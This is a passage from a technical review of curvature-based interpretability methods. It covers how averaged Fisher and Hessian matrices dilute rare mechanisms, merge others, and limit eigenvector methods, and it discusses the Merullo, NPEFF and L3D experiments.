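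*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* treats a direction as flat if its curvature is below a set fraction of the largest, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ depending on the experiment. In the example, a fraction of 10⁻³ would discard the last two mechanisms, while 10⁻⁷ would keep all four.

A method can also keep the most curved directions until they add up to a chosen share of the total curvature. The total is the trace, which averaging preserves because the trace of an average is the average of the traces. Suppose the network stores 10,000 facts of the second kind, each in its own direction and on its own inputs, alongside the common mechanism. The facts together contribute 100 to the trace and the common mechanism contributes 1. Keeping 60% of the total would retain the common mechanism and 5,960 of the facts, and discard the other 4,040 (own arithmetic).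 All the facts have the same averaged curvature, so the choice between them would be arbitrary.

Dilution also matters for methods that add knowledge to a language model. *CrispEdit* (2026) confines an edit to directions with low approximate curvature to limit damage to the model's existing abilities. This protects common abilities more than rare ones, because a direction can have low averaged curvature and still be important on a few inputs.

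### Memorised text in language models

Verbatim memorisation is a useful test of dilution because a memorised passage may depend on weights that few other inputs use. To remove flat directions from OLMo-2, Merullo and colleagues first estimated a K-FAC approximation of the Fisher matrix from about 20 million tokens of text, with labels drawn from the model's predictions. They then edited two of the three weight matrices in the feed-forward blocks of layers 23 to 25, keeping the directions that made up 60% of the total approximate curvature.

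They compared this edit with two others. BalancedSubnet, an existing unlearning method, needs examples of the text to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off. The other used the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a weight matrix into components ordered by size, and removed small components without using curvature. The test passages came from the training data, and the historical quotes were a separate set that none of the methods had used. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

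| Measure, 7-billion-parameter model | Unedited | Curvature edit | SVD edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotes recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

So the flat directions contained weights that the model needed for recitation. But the SVD edit reduced recitation about as much, so the recitation results in this model are weak evidence that curvature in particular identifies those weights. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, which recited 27.7% of the quotes after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

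The edit affected other abilities unequally. The edited model scored 95–106% of its original level on logical reasoning tasks, 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote the same reasoning as before the edit, up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but then answered 220 instead of 260.

The results for single facts are closer to a direct test of dilution. Accuracy on the most common kinds of fact, such as the largest city in a country, changed by a few points at most. For the rarest kinds, such as the head of a company, it fell by as much as 78% relative to the unedited model. Merullo and colleagues ordered the facts only roughly by frequency, using results from an earlier model with different training data. They say they can only speculate about why some tasks depend more on flat directions,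 which might contain precise and sophisticated structure as well as narrow patterns.

They also write that the sharp directions of single examples "largely cancel in the average", but literal cancellation is impossible for a positive semidefinite matrix. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from their employer, Goodfire, more accurately attributes the flatness to rare use and adds that the edit can be heavy-handed.

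Merullo and colleagues had more control over memorisation in an image classifier with 86 million parameters, because they gave 10% of its training images random labels. After the curvature edit, the classifier gave the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The SVD edit removed just as much memorisation, but the classifier then gave the true label for only 58.9% of the randomly labelled images, and its accuracy on new images rose to only 67.8%.

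### Memorised images and tasks in small networks

K-FAC does not record which activations and gradients occur together, so the language-model experiments do not show whether the exact Fisher matrix would separate memorised content in the same way. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, computed the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They expect averaging to divide the curvature of a direction that matters for only one example by the dataset's size, while directions that many examples share keep their curvature.

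In one experiment, researchers added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, and trained the network until it classified every training image correctly. They kept only the most curved directions of one layer at a time. When they kept about 45 directions in the first layer, accuracy on the photographs was close to its maximum, but the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, the two accuracies rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off separated the memorised images from the rest.

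In another experiment, they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels and varied which images they used to compute the Fisher matrix. When they used only correctly labelled images, the most curved directions in the third-to-last layer clearly favoured those images. The separation was weaker when they included mislabelled images, and it broke down when they edited all layers together. The Fisher matrix does not use the dataset's labels, so only the mix of images had changed. Dilution would produce such an effect, since mislabelled images make up about 10% of one average and none of the other.

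Other measurements fit the simple account of dilution less well. Bernstein and colleagues calculated how many images contribute to each eigenvector of the averaged matrix. If image i contributes curvature cᵢ along an eigenvector, the participation ratio over n images is

(Σᵢ cᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ cᵢ²).

The ratio is 1 if all images contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. In the first layer of the network trained on noise images, it fell by only about a factor of ten from the most curved directions to the flattest. The photographs dominated the most curved directions and the noise images contributed mainly to the flattest, as dilution predicts. But in the network trained on wrong labels, mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in the same proportion across the whole range of curvature. Keeping only the most curved directions of that layer still affected the two groups differently.

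The researchers also removed the leading eigenvectors of a single image's Fisher matrix from the weights. With ten classes, this matrix has at most nine directions with nonzero curvature. Removing nine directions based on one noise image lowered accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while test accuracy on photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The noise images therefore did not each have a separate direction. Removing nine directions based on one mislabelled photograph left accuracy on the whole group's assigned labels at 99.8%, so the mislabelled photographs came closer to having separate directions.

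A third experiment used small transformers that had to infer a linear rule from pairs of numbers. When the training data contained few rules, the transformers first learned to infer new rules and later overfitted to the training rules. Keeping only the most curved directions of the second block's feed-forward layer worsened performance on the training rules but improved it on new rules, closing about half the gap to the best performance reached earlier in training. In all other layers, the same edit worsened performance on both.

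Bernstein and colleagues also solved a linear model in which low curvature has a different cause. Some input features predict the label, while "barcode" features are random numbers with variance 1 that only help the model fit wrong labels. In a linear model with squared error, a feature's curvature is its average square, so a weak feature has low curvature even if the model uses it on every input. With n training examples, r predictive features and d barcode features, curvature distinguishes a predictive feature from the barcode features only if the predictive feature's variance is above 1 + √(d/(n − r)). For n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 100, this threshold is about 1.32 (own arithmetic). Discarding flat directions would therefore remove part of a useful feature with variance 1.2 along with the noise. With few wrong labels, the model predicted best when it kept every direction.

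## How averaged Fisher matrices merge mechanisms

Averaging can shrink the curvature of a rarely used mechanism and cancel couplings between parameters that the network always uses together. It can also merge mechanisms that the network never uses on the same input. This happens because different sets of per-input matrices can have the same average, so networks with different mechanisms can have the same averaged Fisher matrix.

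### Different mechanisms with the same average

For a network with one output and squared error, the Fisher matrix on input i is jᵢjᵢᵀ, where jᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. A forum post, *short version information loss greater than basin flatness*, places these gradients side by side as the columns of one matrix. If we divide that matrix by √n, where n is the number of inputs, and call the result M, the averaged Fisher matrix is

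Ḡ = MMᵀ.

Now let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

(MQ)(MQ)ᵀ = MQQᵀMᵀ = MMᵀ = Ḡ.

The columns of MQ are mixtures of the original gradients and may belong to a quite different network, but they give the same average matrix Ḡ. They also span the same space as the original gradients, so Ḡ shows which directions affect the outputs to first order, but not how to divide those directions among mechanisms.

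Statisticians call this the rotation problem. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions* (2013), it has been an important issue since the psychologist Charles Spearman's work in 1904. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (Janzamin, Ge and colleagues, 2019) describes a simplified version of his method, in which a student's score on a test is verbal ability times the test's verbal demand, plus quantitative ability times its quantitative demand. The sum and difference of the two abilities would reproduce every score equally well if we adjusted the demands to match (own example), so we can't tell from the scores alone which pair of abilities is the real one.

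Janzamin and colleagues also discuss a model even closer to our problem, in which each document has one topic and each topic has its own word probabilities. The table of how often two words occur together is then a sum of outer products, one for each topic's word probabilities, weighted by the topic's frequency. Ḡ has the same form when each input uses one mechanism, with the share of inputs using a mechanism replacing the topic's frequency and the gradient replacing the word probabilities. Janzamin and colleagues warn that matrix methods often leave the topics ambiguous. A table of how often three words occur together can identify the topics even when their word probabilities are not orthogonal, but a Fisher matrix contains only products of two derivatives.

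### A worked example

Suppose a network has two mechanisms with output gradients a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and uses each alone on half of the inputs (own example and arithmetic, as in the rest of this subsection). The averaged Fisher matrix is

Ḡ = ½aaᵀ + ½bbᵀ = [[0.68, 0.24], [0.24, 0.32]].

At least two other kinds of network have the same average:

| Network | Output gradients | Share of inputs |
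|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping mechanisms | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 50% and 50% |
| Two orthogonal mechanisms | (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, −0.894) | 80% and 20% |
| No separate mechanisms | A new direction on each input, from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Ḡ | 100% |

The last row shows how much information the average loses. Janzamin and colleagues similarly say that, for data in general, using only pairwise moments amounts to a Gaussian approximation.

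The averaged Fisher matrix does not even determine the number of mechanisms. Two mechanisms with orthogonal gradients of length 1, each used on half of the inputs, give ½[[1, 0], [0, 1]]. Three mechanisms with gradients (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each used on a third of the inputs, give the same matrix.

Extra knowledge can narrow the choice. If we know that the network in the first row has exactly two mechanisms, equally strong and equally frequent, then only a and b fit, up to sign. But with ten mechanisms in independent directions, the rotation Q has 45 free angles. Knowing that all ten contribute equally to the average imposes only nine conditions, which generally leaves 36 angles undetermined.

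### What the eigenvectors find

The eigenvalues of Ḡ in the example are 0.8 and 0.2, with eigenvectors along a + b = (1.6, 0.8) and a − b = (0.4, −0.8), neither of which is a mechanism. On every input, the curvature is 0.8 along the first unit eigenvector and 0.2 along the second. An eigenvector method would therefore find two mechanisms that are always active together, although the network's two actual mechanisms are never active on the same input. A method that keeps the most curved directions until they make up 80% of the total curvature would keep only a + b and find a single mechanism.

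We could instead define a mechanism by the parameter change that affects the output only on the inputs that use that mechanism. This change is (0.8, −0.6) for a and (0, 1) for b. These directions are not eigenvectors either, and they are not orthogonal to each other.

Ambiguous eigenvectors do not cause this failure. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) explains that a symmetric matrix determines its eigenvectors, up to scaling, if its eigenvalues are distinct. The eigenvalues in the example are distinct, so every correct program returns a + b and a − b. Requiring the eigenvectors to be orthogonal makes them unique, but it also rules out a and b, which are not orthogonal. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) gives orthogonality as an example of the very stringent conditions under which matrix decompositions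 are unique.

Eigenvectors can mix mechanisms even when the mechanisms are orthogonal. If a and b were orthogonal and equally weighted, any rotated pair of axes in their plane would be valid eigenvectors, as in the additive network earlier. *Discovery of Latent Factors in High-dimensional Data Using Tensor Methods* (2016) describes the same ambiguity for any matrix with equal eigenvalues. A tiny coupling is then enough to determine the eigenvectors. Suppose the network uses both mechanisms on one input in 1,000 and otherwise uses each alone equally often. The eigenvalues become 0.5015 and 0.4995, and the eigenvectors are again a + b and a − b (own arithmetic).

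Because high-dimensional spaces have room for a great many nearly orthogonal vectors, one might hope that real mechanisms overlap too little for this to matter. Whether that is true depends on how much their averaged curvatures differ. Two mechanisms need two different eigenvectors, so the table pairs a with the first eigenvector (the one with the larger curvature) and b with the second, and gives the angle within each pair for gradients of length 1 (own arithmetic):

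| Cosine between a and b | Share of inputs that use a | Angle from a to first eigenvector | Angle from b to second eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 26.6° | 63.4° |
| 0.6 | 60% | 19.1° | 56.0° |
| 0.6 | 90% | 3.1° | 40.0° |
| 0.01 | 50% | 44.7° | 45.3° |
| 0.01 | 60% | 1.1° | 1.7° |

The eigenvectors are good estimates of both mechanisms when the mechanisms barely overlap and have clearly different frequencies. If the frequencies are equal, the eigenvectors mix the mechanisms, however small the overlap is. If the overlap is large and one mechanism dominates, the first eigenvector is nearly correct for that mechanism, but the second is a poor estimate of the rarer one because it must be at right angles to the first.

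In a large network, many mechanisms probably have similar averaged curvatures. The previous section's example had 10,000 equally rare facts, each in its own orthogonal direction. Their eigenvalues are all equal, so rotating these directions among themselves gives equally valid eigenvectors, and the matrix leaves about 50 million rotation angles undetermined (own arithmetic). This is less of a problem for Merullo and colleagues' broad bands of directions than for single eigenvectors, because rotating directions within a band does not change the space it spans.

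Some evidence favours single eigenvectors. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) found that different Hessian eigenvectors in classifiers encode different sections of the boundary between classes. The number of these eigenvectors usually matched the number of unusually large eigenvalues, and grew with the complexity of the boundary. This is compatible with the table if the inputs near different sections have nearly orthogonal gradients and different total curvatures. But a section of the boundary is a set of inputs where the prediction changes, and one mechanism could shape several sections, or several mechanisms could shape one. The result therefore gives some support for using eigenvectors to describe behaviour, but less evidence about whether they separate computations.

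Another defence of eigenvectors is that they can identify the space that the mechanisms span, and a later rotation could find the mechanisms within it. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) develops this idea for principal components. The rotation needs each sample's coordinates along the components, which contain information beyond pairwise averages, so it requires per-input data as well as Ḡ.

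### Merging through a shared parameter

Clustering does not require mechanisms to be orthogonal, but it can merge mechanisms that share a parameter. Circuit superposition allows this sharing, and the shared parameter can connect two mechanisms even if they never run together.

Consider a network with output u·v·x₁ + v·w·x₂, where all three weights are 1 and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally frequent (own example and arithmetic). On the first input it uses u and v, and on the second it uses v and w. The output gradients in (u, v, w) are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so the averaged Fisher matrix is:

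| | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| v | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| w | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The normalised coupling is 0.5/√(0.5 × 1), or about 0.71, both between u and v and between v and w. Suppose a method links every pair of parameters whose coupling exceeds a cut-off and puts each connected set of parameters in one group. Any cut-off below this value merges all three weights, although u and w have no coupling. Any higher cut-off leaves three groups of one weight each. The correct groups are {u, v} and {v, w}, which share v, so a method that assigns each parameter to a single group cannot return them.

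Longer chains make the merge worse. If ten equally frequent mechanisms each share one parameter with the next, there are 11 parameters, and each neighbouring pair has a normalised coupling of at least 0.5. A cut-off of 0.4 puts all 11 in one group, including those of the first and last mechanisms, which share neither parameters nor inputs (own arithmetic).

Stricter clustering helps in some cases. If each mechanism in the three-weight network had two private weights, the coupling within each private pair would be 1, while each private weight's coupling to v would still be 0.71. A cut-off of 0.8 would then separate the two pairs correctly but leave v in a group by itself, so both mechanisms would be incomplete. Lange and colleagues search for clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Their method might also cut a long chain, but it would still have to put the shared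 parameter on one side of the cut.

Because of the rotation problem, a better clustering rule can't solve this in general, even if it allows groups to overlap. Rotating the gradients above by 45° gives a second network with gradients (1, 2, 1)/√2 on half of its inputs and (1, 0, −1)/√2 on the other half. Its averaged Fisher matrix is exactly the one in the table (own arithmetic).

In the second network, u and w affect the output on every input. Their coupling is 0.5 on half of the inputs and −0.5 on the rest, so it averages to zero. The average is also zero in the first network, but because u and w are never active together. If we group parameters by joint use, u and w belong together only in the second network, so any rule that uses only the average must group them incorrectly in one of the networks.

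### Restoring the residual term

In the example with gradients a and b, the full Hessian can't separate the merged mechanisms either if the output is linear in the parameters, as it is for θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with a and b as the inputs. The full Hessian includes a residual term, containing second derivatives of the output, that the Fisher matrix leaves out. For a linear output, this term is zero on every input, whatever the labels, so the averaged full Hessian is again [[0.68, 0.24], [0.24, 0.32]].

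The three-weight network has a residual term because it multiplies weights. Let e₁ and e₂ be the mean output errors on inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), respectively. The averaged full Hessian couples u and v by ½(1 + e₁) and v and w by ½(1 + e₂), but still does not couple u and w (own arithmetic). At a stationary point, e₁ and e₂ are both zero, for the same reason as in the chain u·v·x. The averaged full Hessian then equals the Fisher matrix and produces the same merge.

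Before training has converged, the errors can change the groups, but the resulting groups don't match the mechanisms. If e₁ and e₂ are both −1, the two couplings disappear, which separates the mechanisms from each other but also separates the two weights within each one. If only e₁ is −1, u is alone and v stays with w. As in the two-label chain, the grouping depends on the labels.

More generally, different sets of per-input matrices can still give the same averaged full Hessian. Allowing these matrices to have negative curvature makes even more such sets possible.

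### Digits and patterns in one classifier

In a 2023 experiment, two researchers in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment research, tried to use Hessian eigenvectors to separate mechanisms in a trained image classifier. The classifier could solve its task in two ways, which they called generalisations, and they wanted to find and disable one while leaving the other intact. They described the experiment in a forum post, *decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*.

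The training images combined two datasets. One contained handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. The other contained random black-and-white patterns on a 6 × 6 grid, enlarged to the same size, each with a random label from 0 to 9. Each training image was the pixel average of a digit and a pattern with the same label, so a network could find the label from either part.

The convolutional network trained on these mixed images classified about 95% of them correctly. It also classified more than 50% of pure digits and more than 50% of pure patterns correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. The network had therefore learned something about both parts, although either would have been enough to classify the mixed images. For the main experiments, the researchers used a version with extra pretraining, which gave it high accuracy on both pure datasets and made the two generalisations easier to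 measure.

To disable one generalisation, they computed the Hessian of the loss separately on each pure dataset. They then changed the weights by

Δθ = t(I − VᵀV)v.

Here v is a top eigenvector for the dataset on which performance should fall, the rows of V are the top eigenvectors for the dataset on which performance should be preserved, and t sets the size of the change. Multiplying v by I − VᵀV removes the part of v that lies in the span of the rows of V.

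Whichever dataset was targeted, the loss on it rose while the loss on the protected dataset stayed low. On mixed images, the loss was between the two pure losses and below their average. The post describes the two modules as independent, at least for their top directions, but leaves the detailed argument to a later post.

The example with gradients a and b shows why separate datasets help (own arithmetic). The Fisher matrix for the inputs that use a is aaᵀ, whose only eigenvector with nonzero curvature is a. The formula with v = b and a protected gives (0, 0.8), which changes the output by 0.64 on the inputs that use b and not at all on those that use a. Moving along either eigenvector of the combined matrix instead changes the output by the same magnitude on both kinds of input. The formula works even if a and b aren't orthogonal, but we must know in advance which inputs use which mechanism.

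Without the pure datasets, the method had no such information. The researchers write that it is "not possible to simply split the Hessian eigenvalues" of the combined algorithm into two generalisations. After trying many set-ups without success, they found an alternative they call sphere search, which uses a second network to push the weights far from the minimum along certain Hessian directions until one module breaks. They showed that this works on a small network for modular addition (adding numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number), where the modules were still recognisable after 10 units of movement and one broke after 15. For the digit-and-pattern classifier, they had only "promising, though not definitive" results.

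This failure is consistent with the rotation problem, but it does not prove that rotation was the cause. Every mixed image contained both a digit and a pattern, so the network probably used both mechanisms on most inputs, and a per-input Hessian would then contain both too. If we group parameters by joint use on the mixed images, the two mechanisms may not even belong in separate groups. The pure datasets added new images on which the network used one mechanism without the other, rather than just sorting the existing images.

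*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a follow-up post about the same kind of classifier, gives a more direct comparison with the eigenvectors. It reports that the generalisations can't be distinguished close to the minimum, where a quadratic function approximates the loss well. The directions that preserve one generalisation and disable the other looked somewhat like random vectors with fairly high curvature, and did not appear to be Hessian eigenvectors. We would expect this if each eigenvector mixes the mechanisms. In the example with a and b, the direction (0, 1) affects only the inputs that use b, and its averaged curvature is 0.32, between the eigenvalues of 0.2 and 0.8 (own arithmetic).

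The loss on mixed images had high curvature along directions that disable one of two redundant mechanisms, within the range of the ten or so largest eigenvalues. The researchers had expected it to be flat along these directions. To explain the result, they suppose that each mechanism recognises 90% of images with certainty and guesses on the rest, and that the two guess on mostly different images. One mechanism alone guesses on 10% of images, but both together guess on only 1%, so losing one makes the loss about ten times as large. A mechanism can therefore have high curvature on the combined data even when another mechanism solves the same task.

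The generalisations became distinct further from the minimum. Each corresponded to a "sloped canyon" in the loss, a path along which the loss rises slowly, with steeper rises to either side. The quadratic approximation at the minimum does not include this shape, so no averaged curvature matrix computed there contains it. Sphere search moves far enough to reach this region, which may be why it succeeded on modular addition.

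Another follow-up from October 2023, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, concerns the number of mechanisms rather than their directions. Networks for modular addition often learn several circuits that each solve the task, between 4 and 7 in the largest case tested. The post argues that the result of counting Hessian eigenvalues for such a network depends on which directions count as free. If a direction is free when it preserves any one circuit, the effective number of parameters is zero. If it must preserve all of them, the number grows in proportion to the number of circuits. Neither count shows which curved directions belong to the same circuit.

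These posts study small networks and give many results only as graphs. They show that Hessian eigenvectors can help disable a mechanism when we already have data that isolates it. The evidence that eigenvectors of the combined Hessian mix mechanisms is more tentative because it consists of a brief statement in the first post and a visual comparison in the second.

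## Decomposing curvature or gradients input by input

Averaging merges mechanisms because many different sets of per-input matrices have the same mean. One remedy is to search for mechanisms before averaging, as two published methods do. Non-negative per-example Fisher factorisation (NPEFF) breaks up each input's Fisher matrix into components that many inputs share. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) breaks up gradients in a similar way.

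Per-input Fisher matrices can identify gradient directions that the eigenvectors of their average do not. The previous section's network has gradient a = (1, 0) on half of its inputs and b = (0.6, 0.8) on the other half, so its two per-input Fisher matrices are aaᵀ and bbᵀ. If aaᵀ is written as a sum of matrices hhᵀ with positive weights, every h must be parallel to a, because aaᵀ has zero curvature along (0, 1) and nonnegative curvatures cannot cancel. By the same reasoning, every h in such a sum for bbᵀ must be parallel to b. The eigenvectors a + b and a − b of the averaged matrix therefore cannot appear in either sum (own arithmetic). In the three-weight network u·v·x₁ + v·w·x₂, the per-input gradients likewise give the two overlapping groups that clustering could not return.

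### How NPEFF works

*NPEFF* (Matena and Raffel, 2023) assumes that a network has a fixed set of sub-computations and uses only a few of them on each input. If a sub-computation always involves the same parameters, it should contribute similarly to the Fisher matrix of every input on which the network uses it.

The method begins by computing a Fisher matrix for each input. With C classes, this matrix is the sum over classes k of the outer product of √pₖ∇log pₖ with itself, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The method can therefore store C vectors instead of the full matrix. That is still too many for a language model, which has one class for every token in its vocabulary. The journal version, *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (Matena and Raffel, 2026), adds random projections, which compress data by taking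 random combinations of its entries. One projection mixes the classes, so the method computes gradients for a few random combinations of classes instead of for every class. Another reduces the number of entries in each gradient. Random projections roughly preserve the inner products between vectors, and the decomposition uses only inner products, so it should give about the same result on the compressed data.

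Each Fisher matrix is then scaled to norm 1. Without this step, a few unusual inputs with very large matrices dominated the components. Writing Fᵢ for the scaled matrix of input i, NPEFF looks for vectors hⱼ and nonnegative coefficients Wᵢⱼ that minimise

Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ‖².

The vectors hⱼ are directions in parameter space that all inputs share, and Wᵢⱼ is the contribution of component j on input i. The user chooses the number of components. The algorithm alternates between updating the coefficients Wᵢⱼ and updating the vectors, but at first it must update only the vectors. If the vectors still fit badly, updating the coefficients can set them all to zero, and they then stay at zero because the update is multiplicative.

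Matena and Raffel note that the problem NPEFF solves is a variant of INDSCAL, a 1970 technique for analysing differences between people. INDSCAL decomposes one table of similarities per person, and NPEFF decomposes one Fisher matrix per input.

To interpret a component, researchers look at the inputs with its highest coefficients. They can also test it by changing the weights. For a small parameter change d, the decomposition predicts that the KL divergence between the old and new predictions on input i is about

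½αᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(hⱼ·d)²,

where αᵢ is the norm of the Fisher matrix before scaling. A change d that has a large product with one hⱼ and small products with the others should mainly affect the inputs that use component j. In 2023, Matena and Raffel took d = hⱼ and removed its overlap with other components, except those very similar to hⱼ. The later version has hⱼ only in compressed form, so it searches for a sparse parameter change whose compressed form matches.

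### What NPEFF found in trained networks

The 2023 experiments used BERT, an early language model from Google, after further training on two tasks. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Matena and Raffel computed components from 50,000 inputs per task and inspected them on new inputs. Most components seemed to follow a recognisable pattern. For example, the top inputs of one were pairs of questions that asked the same thing about different places in India.

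On the sentence task, changing the weights for one component altered predictions on its top 128 inputs a median of 7.64 times as much as on random inputs. The median was 5.26 for a simpler version of NPEFF, which keeps only the diagonal of each Fisher matrix and so ignores couplings between weights. In an image classifier with 1,000 classes, the simpler version did better, with a ratio of 4.81 against 2.45 for the full version. Matena and Raffel suspect that their compressed matrices were poor approximations when an image had many plausible classes.

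This ratio measures how rare a component is as well as how selective it is. A perfectly selective change can reach a ratio of at most 2 if half of all inputs use the mechanism equally strongly, and at most 100 if 1% do (own arithmetic).

They also tested NPEFF on a transformer built with Tracr, a tool that turns a program into network weights, so they knew what the transformer computed. The program solved a simplified version of the sentence task. The top inputs for a component all shared at least one concept from the program for 30 of 32 components in one run and 92 of 128 in another. This tests how NPEFF sorts the inputs, but not whether the vectors hⱼ match the weights that implement each concept.

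The 2026 version covers newer language models and compares NPEFF with several alternatives. Gradient clustering, which Matena and Raffel credit to Michaud and colleagues (2023), compares inputs by their gradients and places each input in exactly one group. Another alternative applies NPEFF to a single gradient per input, the one for the predicted class, instead of the whole Fisher matrix. Two others are singular value decomposition of the gradients and sparse autoencoders, which extract features from activations.

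The following results are for GPT-2 Medium on two tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and sorting questions into ten topics. The "predicted" columns give the share of components whose top inputs have the same predicted class. The "true only" columns give the share whose top inputs have the same correct class but not the same predicted class. The last two columns give the geometric mean of the perturbation ratio over components.

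| Method | Reviews: predicted | Reviews: true only | Topics: predicted | Topics: true only | Reviews: ratio | Topics: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 67.0% | 16.0% | 16.9% | 4.3% | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| NPEFF on gradients | 67.0% | 16.0% | 95.1% | 0.2% | 37.0 | 30.6 |
| Gradient clustering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 3.77 | 9.66 |
| SVD of gradients | 19.9% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 14.7 | 5.40 |
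| Sparse autoencoder | 26.0% | 3.9% | 5.1% | 2.5% | – | – |

Matena and Raffel want to find all the factors that influence a prediction, including those that other factors outweigh. A component that follows the correct class even when the network predicts another could be such a factor. Gradient clustering finds no such components, since its groups almost always follow the predicted class. NPEFF finds the most, but on the topic task they make up only 4.3% of its components. About 79% follow neither the correct class nor the predicted class, and these could be other real factors or noise.

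The first two rows match on reviews because, with two classes, the gradients of the two log-probabilities point in opposite directions. The per-input Fisher matrix is therefore the outer product of one gradient with itself, up to scale, and scaling to norm 1 makes the two methods identical (own derivation). With ten classes, the gradient for the predicted class leaves out much of what the Fisher matrix contains, but it is faster to compute. For a 360-million-parameter model on the topic task, a Fisher matrix took about 3.5 seconds per input and a gradient 0.4 seconds.

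To check whether the components were interpretable, Matena and Raffel showed groups of five inputs to human raters and the language model Gemini 3 Thinking, and asked whether each group had a common theme. Half the groups were the top inputs of a component and half were random. For GPT-2 Medium on the topic task, Gemini found a theme in 92% of the component groups and in none of the random ones.

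Closer study of single components gave less clear results. One component in the review task responded to praise for a person's work on a film. When the researchers had its top reviews rewritten to be negative, its average coefficient fell from 0.192 to 0.014, and when they removed people's names instead, it fell to 0.094. But they could also write reviews that praised actors and directors by name and had a coefficient of zero. A component in the topic task responded to "What is your favorite Coldplay song?" but not to "What is your favorite song?", which belonged mainly to other components.

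If the network handles both questions in the same way, NPEFF has made a false split. The risk grows with the number of components. When Matena and Raffel raised this number from 32 to 512, general components tended to divide into narrower ones. In the 2023 experiments, for example, a component for contradictory words divided into one for colours and one for "cat" and "dog". The results also became less repeatable. For the review task, the average cosine similarity between the directions of components from different random starts fell from 0.93 with 32 components to 0.85 with 512, and the similarity of their coefficients fell from 0.83 to 0.61.

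The perturbation tests are evidence that the directions matter more for some inputs than for others, but Matena and Raffel acknowledge that the tests "fall short of proving that the model implements particular algorithms". The researchers also tried to repair the model by perturbing 48 components that seemed to represent faulty rules in the sentence task, but accuracy rose by at least 0.5% for only four of them.

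### How L3D works

L3D, a method by Chrisman and colleagues, decomposes gradients instead of matrices. It pairs each input with another chosen at random and uses the second input's output as a fixed reference. It then computes the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the divergence between the first input's output and this reference. The divergence is squared error for regression and KL divergence for classification. L3D uses a second input because comparing the network's output with itself would give zero error and a zero gradient.

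L3D learns one matrix that turns each gradient into a short list of numbers, one per candidate mechanism, and another that turns the list back into a gradient. Before reconstructing the gradients, it keeps only the largest numbers in the batch, normally 10% of them, and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the difference between the original and reconstructed gradients. Each candidate mechanism, or "subnetwork", is a direction in parameter space. To save memory, L3D restricts the part of each direction within a given weight matrix to low rank, meaning it is a sum of a few outer products.

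Chrisman and colleagues also considered using a uniform output or the mean output as the reference. A uniform output ignores the outputs the network actually produces, and the mean output might average away relationships between them. Using another input's output avoids both problems but makes the gradients noisier. All three options seemed to work on toy models in early trials, but they were not compared rigorously.

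They tested L3D on four small networks whose mechanisms they could predict from the task. The inputs were sparse, so that few features were active at once. In the table, the error is the size of the difference between original and reconstructed gradients, relative to the size of the original gradients:

| Network's task | Directions learned | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce 5 features through 2 hidden units | One per feature | 19% |
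| Output 10 weighted sums of 10 features through 5 hidden units | One per feature | 6.4% |
| Output weighted sums of 30 features, active in groups of 5 | One per group | – |
| Square each of 5 features, using 4 hidden layers | One per feature | 32% |

The mechanisms in the second network share weights. This circuit superposition rules out an eigenvector method, but L3D still separated the mechanisms. Chrisman and colleagues used its directions to recover the weights of the sums, which correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92). They attribute the 19% error in the first network to interference between features. Much of the 32% error probably came from keeping only 10% of the numbers, which with five directions allows only half a direction per input on average.

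The third result is less informative than it looks, because L3D had only 8 directions for 30 features and so could not have given each feature its own. Counting each group as one mechanism is still reasonable, since the five features in a group were always active together. When Chrisman and colleagues removed the spare directions, training often got stuck in a poor solution.

Chrisman and colleagues tested their method on a small language model trained on children's stories. Using 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each, they decomposed the weights of one attention block into 100 directions, with an error of 40%. (They call it block 7 in the text but list the parameters of layer 4.) Many directions had a recognisable pattern. For example, one mainly affected the prediction after "Once upon", and another the prediction after "Thank". For an image classifier, the error was lower, at 23%, but the directions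 were harder to interpret and 40% were never active. They describe these trials as primarily qualitative, and they perturbed the weights only in the toy networks.

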